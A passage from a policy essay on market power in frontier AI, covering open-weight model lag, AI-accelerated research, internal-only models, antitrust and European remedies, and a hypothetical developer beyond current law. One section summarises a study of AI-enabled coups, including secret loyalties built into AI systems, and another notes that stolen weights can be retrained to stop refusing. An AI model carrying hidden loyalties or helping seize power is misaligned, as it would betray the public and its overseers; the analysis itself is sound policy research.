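Revenue is more concentrated. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August and described Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly. The writer Benjamin Todd put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. These estimates suggest Anthropic earned very roughly two-thirds of the pair's revenue, and its share of the whole market would be smaller. The order could change again. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at about tenfold.

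An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so it gives customers an alternative that no developer can withdraw. To measure how far such models trail, Raschka took the score of each one and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Other researchers used narrower tests:

| What the researchers measured | Best open-weight model or trend | How far behind |
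|---|---|---|
| General capability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China | 93 days |
| General capability, American models only (Raschka) | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | Trend across models | About 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | GLM-5.3, from China | 6 to 7 months |

The third row comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and the last from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it was released in November, and the gap grows each day until the next release. Several earlier open-weight models were also two to six months behind at launch, so the lag has not clearly widened or narrowed since 2024.

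These results support Goldstein and Salib's argument about fast following. A developer that doubled its prices would soon lose many customers to a slightly older model that anyone can run. But the comparison measures the lag from the day a closed model goes on sale, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true lag is therefore probably longer, by an unknown amount.

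### How AI research could widen a small lead

In most industries, a leader's product does not help it invent the next one much faster. But if frontier models can do AI research, the developer with the best model may also improve its models fastest. Sytsma's RAND study of competing economies rests partly on this idea.

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them three months behind. When a developer reaches a certain level, its models double the pace of its research, and after another 12 months' worth of progress they double it again. The table measures progress in months of work at the original pace, counted from the level where research first speeds up:

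| Months after the leader's first speed-up | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

The follower stays three months behind the leader, but after nine months the gap in capability has quadrupled. If research sped up enough, a three-month lag that looks harmless at today's pace could become a very large gap in capability. The lag itself would also grow if the leader had more chips, or if the follower had relied on copying models that the leader no longer released. The capability gap would shrink if both developers reached a limit that better models could not overcome.

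The best evidence on whether such a speed-up has begun comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concludes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

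Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested two possible explanations: the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than other developers do.

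METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

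Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has given a reason to be cautious about claims based on faster programming. If a researcher spends half the week coding and half on work that AI does not speed up, making the coding ten times as fast cuts the time needed for the same work to 55 per cent, so the researcher gets less than twice as much done. Even instant coding would only double the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion. His argument also has less force against METR's main estimate, because the index measures how good the finished models are rather than how fast people write code.

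Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models as low but says the models might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

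METR also tracks each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Most of the tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check, so the results are weaker evidence of how well models would manage a company or run a laboratory experiment.

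When AI progresses faster, the same lag in months leaves a larger gap in capability. Mozilla estimated that the time horizons of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so an open-weight model 4.4 months behind could handle tasks a little over half as long as those closed models could handle. If the time horizons of closed models double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found for the frontier, a model with the same lag could handle tasks less than half as long.

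These findings make it unsafe to assume that competitors will always catch up as easily as DeepSeek did in 2024, but they don't show that Anthropic is pulling away. METR did not examine any other developer as closely, and OpenAI or Google may be speeding up just as much.

### Gaining an advantage without selling anything

A developer can use an unreleased model to design its next model, write its software, or choose investments. Competitors cannot test an unreleased model or train their own models on its answers.

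One developer may already be pulling ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. From public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once but otherwise kept its old pace. He also quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who stresses that the companies can apply far more computing power than their customers and so get more out of the same model.

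Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Others wanted training to stop altogether. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

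A company could therefore gain a hidden advantage for good reasons. If it withholds a dangerous model from the public but uses it in its own research, it protects its customers while increasing its lead. After the *Trinko* ruling, an American court would be very unlikely to treat this as monopolization, and caution about safety is an ordinary business reason for not selling a product.

A developer that withholds a model also gives up sales that pay for chips, and a competitor that released a similar model could take the customers and use their money to catch up. Axios described strong internal models at two companies, so neither has this advantage to itself. The danger is greatest if one developer's internal model becomes so useful for research that the company gains more by keeping it than by selling it, and if the company can afford to forgo the sales.

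### From a lead in AI to economic dominance

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how a lead in AI could turn into control of other industries, a possibility he considers unlikely but catastrophic. In his scenario, a government afraid of losing to China exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, helps to finance them and starts to favour particular companies. Those companies can then borrow cheaply and buy up energy suppliers, chip-makers and the businesses that use their models.

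AI developers could also gain control without buying anything, through what economists call the *hold-up problem*: once a customer has reorganised its business around a supplier, the supplier can raise its price. Suppose an accounting firm replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with a model that costs $4 million. Once the staff have gone, the developer can charge $10 million or more before the firm would rehire. If another developer sells an equally good model for $4 million and switching would cost $1 million, the first can overcharge by only about $1 million in total.

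The hold-up problem is a clear case of private power. Carvalho adds that a developer could punish particular customers by cutting them off. It could also quietly give them a worse version, which they would find hard to prove.

Carvalho takes seriously the possibility that good models will become cheap and plentiful, which would prevent this outcome. The profits might then go to companies that build popular services on top of the models. During the internet boom of the 1990s, investors expected large profits from Cisco, which supplied equipment, but Google, Facebook and Amazon gained much more. A company that built such services on AI models could still become very powerful, with few staff shortages to slow its growth.

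In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) give a more general reason to expect larger companies. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because much useful knowledge is local. A shopkeeper knows things about the neighbourhood that no planner could write down or have time to consider. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens both obstacles, since it can record much more of what people know and process far more of it at once.

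They model a headquarters and *N* local managers and ask who should own the local businesses. Central ownership helps to coordinate the businesses, but managers who own nothing have less reason to work at improving them. In the model, central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs the businesses together, *K* is the number of businesses headquarters can track, and α is the share of the value that a manager could produce alone. With ten managers and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than six times as productive if headquarters can track only two businesses. If AI lets it track all ten, a gain of about 25 per cent is enough.

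Retailing provides some evidence for this. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent, while companies such as Walmart used computers to move decisions from stores to headquarters. But this happened before modern AI, and cheap imports and better roads may also have helped. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to remain local, for instance when cases are rare, information would take too long to reach headquarters, or the law requires a human.

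Their model explains why companies that use AI might grow, but not why a single developer would own them. Walmart could buy its AI from any of several developers. The model leads to one dominant developer only if that developer keeps a much better system for itself and uses it to run businesses better than everyone else does.

### From a lead in AI to political dominance

Economic dominance would bring political influence through lobbying. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti found this effect on a small scale after ordinary mergers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that AI systems increasingly select and summarise the news, so their owners can affect what voters know. Carvalho points out that nineteenth-century European elites shared power partly because they feared riots and strikes and needed workers to run the factories. AI and robots could remove both reasons for sharing power.

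A small group might also take power directly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a state needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and coups often failed because enough of these people refused. AI that could do their work would remove this protection. The study identifies three main dangers:

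- AI systems in government or the army might be loyal to one leader instead of to the law.
- Someone might secretly build such a loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public.
- A few people might have sole access to abilities, such as planning or hacking, that everyone else lacks.

The group behind such a coup could consist of a head of government, military officers, the managers of an AI company, or some combination. No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reason from history and from what future systems might do. Their argument still matters for competition law because a developer with a modest market share could take part.

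### What could hold a leader back

Slow adoption protects the economy better than it protects the state. A developer cannot exploit the hold-up problem until many customers have dismissed their staff and reorganised their work, which usually takes years. Meanwhile, customers can sign contracts with several suppliers, and governments can see the dependence growing. A political takeover might require AI in only a few institutions, such as the army and the security services, which could adopt it much faster than the economy as a whole.

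Imitation is probably the strongest check at present. As long as a good open-weight model is only three months behind, few businesses depend completely on one developer. But this check works only if someone keeps releasing such models and governments allow it. According to Mozilla, officials in Washington considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Open-weight models are also furthest behind in cybersecurity, one of the abilities that would matter most in a struggle for political power. Imitation works slowly, if at all, against a model that never leaves the company, because competitors have to wait for employees to change jobs or for ideas to leak out.

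Physical limits make rapid economic dominance unlikely. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would rise from $65 billion to $6.5 trillion in two years, about 6 per cent of today's world output. No company could easily obtain enough chips, electricity and data centres to grow that fast. A developer's suppliers could also demand a share of its profits, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes many of the most advanced chips and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Scarcity is less of an obstacle to a developer that uses its existing chips for research instead of serving customers, and it also makes it harder for others to enter the market.

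Other countries are the last check on a dominant developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from China, so a developer that pulled ahead of every American competitor might still face a Chinese one. Customers around the world could also run the Chinese model on their own machines. Any company would find it hard to dominate a foreign government that has its own AI and its own army.

But competition between countries can protect the leading developer at home, as the Cold War protected AT&T. Carvalho expects the race with China to have a similar effect on AI policy. A developer might become so useful to its own government that officials would not dare to restrain it, even if it never dominated the world.

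## Anti-monopoly and ordoliberal proposals for AI, and how far they reach

### Separating the layers of the industry

In 2024, ChatGPT relied on four layers of industry to answer a question: the chatbot, the OpenAI model behind it, Microsoft's data centres and Nvidia's chips. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) found that a handful of companies dominated the lower layers. They proposed rules like those the United States once imposed on railways and telephone networks.

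Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, the business of renting out computing power over the internet. The main proposal would bar them by law from also owning the models and applications that run on it. The precedent is a clause in the Hepburn Act of 1906 that barred railways from carrying goods for companies they partly owned, which removed their reason to favour one coal mine over another. Officials would not have to prove misconduct, only that a company was in both businesses. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or its Gemini models, while a company that only makes models and rents computing power from others would not have to give up anything.

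A separated cloud company could still favour one customer over another, so Narechania and Sitaraman add a duty to serve everyone at the same published prices. They consider this duty weaker on its own, because officials would have to monitor daily conduct and the businesses best placed to complain about the company also depend on it. They would also consider applying the duty to models, and to chip-makers while chips are scarce.

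A common programming interface would make it cheaper for customers to switch models. The cost of switching limits how much a developer can overcharge, so an interface that cut that cost from $1 million to $100,000 would remove nine-tenths of the possible overcharge.

Narechania and Sitaraman also want a *public option*, a cloud that the government owns and rents out. Private clouds could not charge much more than the public one without losing customers. Japan was building a supercomputer for this purpose when they wrote. A government that only bought computing time from the three big clouds and handed it out would strengthen those companies. They think even a true public cloud would add only a little competition, and it would be expensive at the frontier, where training a single model can cost around $1 billion.

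A company that builds applications on a developer's model cannot rely on lawsuits for protection. In a 2009 Supreme Court case, internet providers that rented AT&T's lines complained that AT&T charged them a high wholesale price and its own customers a low retail price, which left them no room to compete. The Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to deal with these providers, and so no duty to treat them as well as its own business. The same reasoning would apply to the application company. It might not sue anyway, since AI companies buy chips, computing power and models from one another.

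Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI's industrial structure is stable enough to regulate even though the technology changes quickly. This has held up better for chips and clouds than for models, where Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI. They also expected little from open-weight models. They seem to have been too pessimistic about the models themselves, since the best one was only about three months behind the frontier in December 2026, but those models still run on the same few companies' chips and clouds.

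### Equal treatment for a developer's customers

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, whose coding assistant ran by default on a version of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice that it was cutting off direct access to several Claude models, and some of Windsurf's frustrated customers left for competitors. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding assistant.

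*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), from a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, proposes that Congress prohibit such conduct. Its draft statute bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similar customers in price, speed, reliability and access to versions of a model. A developer could still charge different prices for faster and slower services, but it could not favour companies it had invested in, charge customers for leaving, or use customers' confidential data to copy their products. It would also have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service. Exceptions cover sanctions, fraud and security threats.

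The trigger is easy to meet, because the draft covers anyone who offers a model to others, whatever their size. It also defines a model so broadly that a small company selling a spam filter might qualify. Congress could fix this with a revenue threshold, as California did in SB 53. Deciding which customers are similar would be harder. Anthropic could argue that a company about to join its main competitor is unlike the others. If a court rejected that argument, OpenAI could perhaps buy access to Claude and train its own models on the answers, because the draft has no clear exception for this.

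Ramzanali and Rajan also answer the claim that no developer stays ahead long enough to matter. They describe a *serial monopoly*, in which developers take turns leading for a few months and each can exploit its customers during its lead. They cite figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, which show that Anthropic received 40 per cent of business spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Squaring and adding these three shares alone gives a concentration index of 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770, well above the 1,800 at which American officials call a market highly concentrated. OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023, so the leader changed in two years while the market stayed concentrated.

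A neutrality rule would have protected Windsurf without proof that Anthropic was a monopolist. But the rule governs how a developer treats customers, so a developer could obey it while its lead grew.

### Personal agents

An AI agent acts for its user, for instance by booking a hotel or choosing an insurance plan. *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, warns that a few companies could control most such choices. Colville (2026) presents the report's argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for consumers since the middle of the year. Google can connect its agent to 29 of its own products and Microsoft to 18, an advantage no newcomer could match.

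Colville expects a dominant agent's owner to charge shops high commissions, steer customers towards businesses that pay, and use personal data to work out the most each person would spend. The owner could also influence which news people see. He thinks these dangers are much smaller where users can easily switch agents. The French competition authority shares some of his worries. In July 2026 it warned about the power of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which together held more than 84 per cent of the sector, according to Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026).

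In an earlier roadmap, the Open Markets Institute proposed familiar remedies, asking regulators to block harmful mergers, cancel restrictive partnerships, break up gatekeepers and guarantee fair access. A June 2026 report by its senior fellow Sally Hubbard, which the institute introduces in *Who Do AI Agents Work For*, gives lawmakers a fairly new choice. They would require either that agents work for their users, as a lawyer must work for a client, or that users know when an agent works for a company.

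A duty of loyalty could apply to every company that offers an agent, without regulators having to define a market or measure market share. Inspectors could partly test compliance from outside the company. Suppose they send 1,000 requests for a room in a town with two equivalent hotels, one of which pays the agent's owner a commission. If the agent picks that hotel 700 times, the owner would probably need to explain why. Subtler bias, such as a slant in political summaries, would be much harder to measure.

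### Ordoliberal rules, full liability and bargaining over data

Modern ordoliberals start from rules that apply to every company. Manuel Wörsdörfer, who wanted the FTC to do the work of Walter Eucken's monopoly office, thinks governments rely too much on voluntary codes for AI, and would combine binding AI law with ordoliberal competition policy. Anselm Küsters and Oakes would make dominant platforms share their data. Making an AI developer do the same would help competitors only where user data still improves models, and much recent progress has come from practice problems that developers design themselves.

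Eucken's principle of liability may be more useful, because it would make a developer pay for the damage its models cause. Narechania and Sitaraman note that cloud companies or developers would have to screen their customers if they were liable for what those customers do, though the cost would also keep some newcomers out.

Ordinary liability stops working when the damage could exceed everything a company owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion considers an experiment that would earn it $1 billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage:

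| | Greatest possible payment | Average cost of the risk | Gain from the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $2 trillion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Liability up to the company's value | $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |

Under full liability the developer would cancel the experiment, but it goes ahead because it can lose no more than $500 billion. Eucken objected to the wide use of limited liability for this kind of reason. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate risks, because an insurer would charge more for reckless experiments, but no insurer could pay out trillions. Liability also doesn't limit a developer's size or how much others depend on it, so a developer that harmed nobody could still grow as powerful as it liked.

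Another proposal would give more power to the people whose work developers use. Nicholas Vincent, Matthew Prewitt and Hanlin Li argue that journalists, researchers, artists and other producers of information should bargain collectively with AI companies. A developer can ignore one writer who refuses permission, but an organisation that spoke for most of a country's newspapers could ask for money or for conditions on the use of its members' work. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a co-operative whose members earn a stake in a model by contributing data.

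American law makes such bargaining risky, because independent sellers who agree on a price can violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. Congress exempted labour and farm organisations in 1914 and would have to create a similar exemption for data. Franz Böhm would have recognised the arrangement as a cartel, even if a sympathetic one. It could also protect the leading developer from newcomers, who would have to pay for data, much of which was free when the leader trained its early models.

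### What American enforcers have done

In January 2025 FTC staff published a study of the partnerships that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had formed with Anthropic and OpenAI. They found, for example, that one cloud company had given a partner developer priority over a start-up for scarce chips. The study led to no orders.

Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, supported part of the report. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he agreed that AI shows great promise and could drive growth, but he objected to a section on "areas to watch". Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* quotes his advice to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism", because it speculated about the future. His colleague Melissa Holyoak also dissented in part. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement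 of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), she credited the country's lead in AI to its business environment. An agency that wants to prevent private power, as Eucken did, has to make some judgements about the future, although Ferguson's caution is sensible in a courtroom.

Ferguson has since said that the FTC would review deals in which a company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying it, which is a way around merger law (Suresh, 2026, *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups*). Google paid $2.4 billion for such a deal with Windsurf after OpenAI's purchase of the company fell through. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal asked the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any of these deals that violate antitrust law. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured its agreement with the chip start-up Groq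 this way to avoid a merger review. The News International's *DOJ probes Nvidia’s $17B Groq AI licensing deal over antitrust evasion concerns* (2026) puts the agreement at $17 billion, while other reports put it at $20 billion.

The department is also looking into an ordinary acquisition, Nvidia's September 2026 agreement to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, the site where developers share open-weight models. Officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. MLex expects that promise to become the main issue in both the US and the EU, in *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*.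 The case matters for any dominant developer because open-weight models are its customers' main alternative, and most of those customers find them through Hugging Face.

A wider investigation of Nvidia began under President Joe Biden. Bao Yilong reports for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that officials are asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq's processors. The FTC is also investigating Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs and has begun to make its own chips. Bloomberg's *Arm Is Said to Face US Antitrust Probe Over Chip Technology* (2026) reports that officials want to know whether Arm will refuse licences to competing chip-makers or offer them worse ones. But the FTC cleared Nvidia's $5 billion investment in Intel without explaining why, according to the Washington Examiner's *FTC clears $5 billion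 Nvidia-Intel deal despite antitrust concerns*.

All these inquiries began with a deal or with the treatment of business customers, and most concern chips. The FTC has also opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, but *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes it as a consumer protection matter, so it doesn't concern their lead over competitors.

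Merger law could become more important if investors lose confidence in AI. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares the industry to the railways, where financial crashes let the strongest companies absorb the others. A developer that had grown by research alone might then buy its failing competitors cheaply, and officials would have grounds to stop it. They would also face pressure to allow the purchases, because the failing companies would otherwise close.

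### European platform law applied to AI

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts duties on gatekeepers that run certain listed services, and AI models are not on the list. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI*, a study from Tilburg University, accepts this gap for now because the list includes the cloud services that developers need. An AI agent could also fall under the Act if officials classified it as a virtual assistant, a search engine or a web browser.

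For now, the Act does more to help new agents than to restrain developers. A gatekeeper that controls a phone's operating system must let users remove its own agent unless the phone can't work without it. It must also give competing agents the same access to the phone's features as its own agent has. If its agent falls into one of the three classes above, it must show users a screen where they can choose another. These duties address Colville's fear that Google and Microsoft will win with agents that only they can build into their products.

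ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* argues that the Act could soon be out of date, since lawmakers wrote it with the established technology companies in mind. OpenAI, for example, became powerful without an operating system or a social network, and a law that opens Google's phones to outside agents may strengthen the company. Lawmakers could add models to the Act's list of covered services, but a model that only its developer uses would still fall below the user thresholds.

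Officials have moved faster under the ordinary rules on abuse of dominance. Claw Times, a website about AI agents, reports that the Italian competition authority and the European Commission imposed interim measures (temporary orders that apply while a case continues) after Meta excluded competing AI assistants from WhatsApp. The site also relays a warning from the magazine Tech Policy Press that a platform can shut out competitors without attracting scrutiny if it never opens to them in the first place. American law after *Trinko* has the same weakness.

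### What a court could do with a trained model

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone. A court could therefore order a developer to license its model far more easily than it could divide a chemical plant. Eucken's plan to license patents to every serious applicant at a reasonable fee would suit models well. Licensees would still need chips to run the model and customers to buy it, just as AT&T's competitors found that they needed more than the patents they received from it in 1956.

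But once a developer has handed over its model weights, nobody can recall the copies, so a successful appeal would come too late. When an appeals court overturned the order to break up Microsoft in 2001, it could restore the company's position completely because the break-up had not happened yet.

Copies may also spread dangerous abilities. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can refuse harmful requests and cut off users who make them, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. A court could limit the licence to a few companies with good security, but each would be another target for thieves. If each of ten holders has an independent 2 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

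A court could instead order the developer to sell access to the model while keeping the weights. The safeguards would stay in place, but competitors would depend on the company the remedy was meant to restrain. Someone would have to supervise prices, speed and refusals for years. The developer could also cite safety whenever it wanted to turn away a strong competitor, and officials would need considerable expertise to tell a real safety concern from an excuse.

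A regulator could also order a developer to delete its model. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, which ran a photo app, delete algorithms it had built with customers' pictures because it had misled them about how it used the pictures. This remedy removes an unlawful advantage without spreading the technology, but it depends on the data having been wrongly obtained. It would also deprive every honest customer of the model.

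If a court split a dominant AI developer in two, each successor could receive a copy of the weights, half of the computing capacity and half of the staff. The immediate loss of quality might be small. If a tenfold increase in computing removes a tenth of a model's errors, a company with half as much computing would make only about 3 per cent more errors. But it could run only half as many experiments, and each successor would have to pay for training runs that the original company paid for only once. The court also could not tell researchers where to work, and most of the best ones might choose the same successor.

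The effect on safety work is harder to predict. Suppose 200 people need three months to test a new model. If a break-up left each company with 100 of them, each would need six months to test its own model, and both would be tempted to test less because the other might finish first. On the other hand, two teams may notice different faults, and officials could compare the companies' methods. If the law already sets how much testing a model needs before anyone may use it, the companies cannot compete by testing less, and the break-up mainly adds cost. Without such a rule, a break-up could make a dangerous race worse.

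### One developer that has broken no rule

These remedies matter only if a court or regulator has grounds to order one. A hypothetical American developer, Alder, makes 35 per cent of the market's sales with an older model. Eighteen months ago, its researchers built a much better model, which Alder uses only internally, to design new models and write software. Alder has made no acquisitions, signed no exclusive contracts and treated its customers equally. It rents computing power from several cloud companies.

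| Tool | Trigger | Does Alder meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2 of the Sherman Act | Monopoly power, and conduct that excludes rivals | No, on both counts |
| Merger law | A merger or acquisition | No |
| Separation of layers | Ownership of both a cloud and models | No, while it only rents |
| AI neutrality | A model on offer to customers | Yes, but mainly for the older model |
| Digital Markets Act | A listed service with enough users | Perhaps for its chatbot, not for the internal model |
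| Germany's section 19a | Paramount significance across markets | Perhaps, but the bans concern conduct Alder avoids |
| Full liability | Damage that someone can prove | Not yet |
| Collective bargaining over data | A need for the members' data | Only weakly |
| California's SB 53 | A training run above 10^26 operations | Yes, but it brings mainly planning and reporting duties |

Alder meets some of these triggers, but none of the resulting rules limits its lead. Its market share is too low for a monopolization case, and a higher share wouldn't help the government much, because even at 92 per cent Alder could argue that it had won with a superior product. Eucken's monopoly office would act at that share, but it would supervise only what Alder sold. Germany can order a sale without proof of abuse, and this power extends to companies of paramount significance across markets. It might therefore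 cover Alder even if Alder weren't dominant, but a German office could hardly divide a research laboratory in California.

AI neutrality comes closest to covering the internal model. Ramzanali and Rajan want to stop developers from favouring their own uses, and their draft covers unequal access to versions of a model. An ambitious regulator might argue that Alder's research department is a customer that receives a better version than everyone else. A court would probably doubt that a department that pays nothing is a customer. If the argument succeeded, Alder would have to sell a model it might have good reason to consider dangerous.

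Some of the proposals could encourage Alder to keep more to itself. The separation rule would apply if Alder built its own data centres and rented out spare capacity, but it could avoid the rule by using all the capacity for its own research. Neutrality duties would also make it a little less attractive to sell models at all. These effects would probably be small while Alder needed income from customers, but they would grow as its internal model became more valuable.

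### How far AI could move during a lawsuit

Suppose that Alder then signs an exclusive contract with a chip-maker, and the government finally has a case. The search case against Google took almost five years from the complaint to the ruling on remedies. METR's researchers found that the length of task the best models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, there would be 60 ÷ 3.6 = 16.7 doublings in five years:

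| Procedure | Time | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim order | 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| Designation and compliance under the Digital Markets Act | about 10 months | 2.8 | 7 times |
| Full lawsuit | 5 years | 16.7 | about 100,000 times |

Models at the start of the lawsuit might handle tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. By the same arithmetic, models at the end would handle tasks that take 2.8 million hours, or about 1,400 years of full-time work.

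The last row is unreliable as a forecast because few trends double 16 times without slowing down, and shortages of chips or electricity could interrupt this one. If the doubling time were seven months, the measure would grow about 380-fold in five years, less than a hundredth of the growth in that row. The measure also mainly covers software tasks.

A more basic caveat is that the law is concerned with a company's power over others, which depends on its lead over competitors. If all developers improved at the same pace, a company three months ahead at the start of a lawsuit would still be three months ahead at the end. The danger arises when the leader pulls away. Even then, a company that a court had divided would stay divided whatever models it made, whereas a duty to license a particular model would be worthless after five years. This favours structural remedies, but judges are most reluctant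 to order them when a market is changing fast.

### Faster ways to intervene

Interim orders address delay, and the WhatsApp case suggests that European officials will use them on AI services. In the United States, a judge can issue a preliminary injunction. In both places, officials must first show that the company has probably broken a rule. An interim order would be suitable if Alder had signed an exclusive contract, but not in the original scenario, where Alder had done nothing unlawful.

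Rules set in advance work faster because officials only have to establish that a company is covered. The neutrality draft, the separation of layers and the duties on gatekeepers all have this advantage. Narechania and Sitaraman add a political reason to write such rules early. At first, officials know too little about a technology to regulate it well, but by the time they understand it, its makers may be strong enough to block them. But lawmakers writing rules in advance must guess which conduct will matter. The Digital Markets Act is only four years old, and its list of covered services already leaves out AI models.

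A limit on computing power would reach a company like Alder more reliably, because even a secret model needs chips. The law could bar any developer from controlling more than 25 per cent of the country's capacity for frontier AI, whether it owns the chips or rents them. If Alder had 40 per cent, it would have to give up three-eighths of its capacity. The state could let competitors rent the surplus or add it to a public cloud. Officials would not need to define a market or show misconduct. Utility holding companies in the 1930s likewise had to break up because of their structure. Few companies make advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, so officials could count most of the capacity.

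Such a limit has its own problems. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of capability about every eight months. If Alder kept 16 months of improvements secret, its 25 per cent share would do as much as 100 per cent using its competitors' methods. Alder could also rent capacity abroad, or spread its work among companies that looked independent, as the holding companies did. The limit might waste chips if competitors used them less well. Officials would also have to slow the country's best developer while foreign competitors kept building, which would be even harder if the government owned part of Alder or depended on its models.

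## The 2026 dispute over an agreed slowdown of AI development

A cap on computing power would slow the leading developer against its will. In 2026, however, several leading developers asked to be slowed, as long as their competitors slowed too. But American antitrust law treats an agreement among competitors to hold back their products as one of the most serious violations, whatever their reasons.

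### From a staff letter to a second appeal

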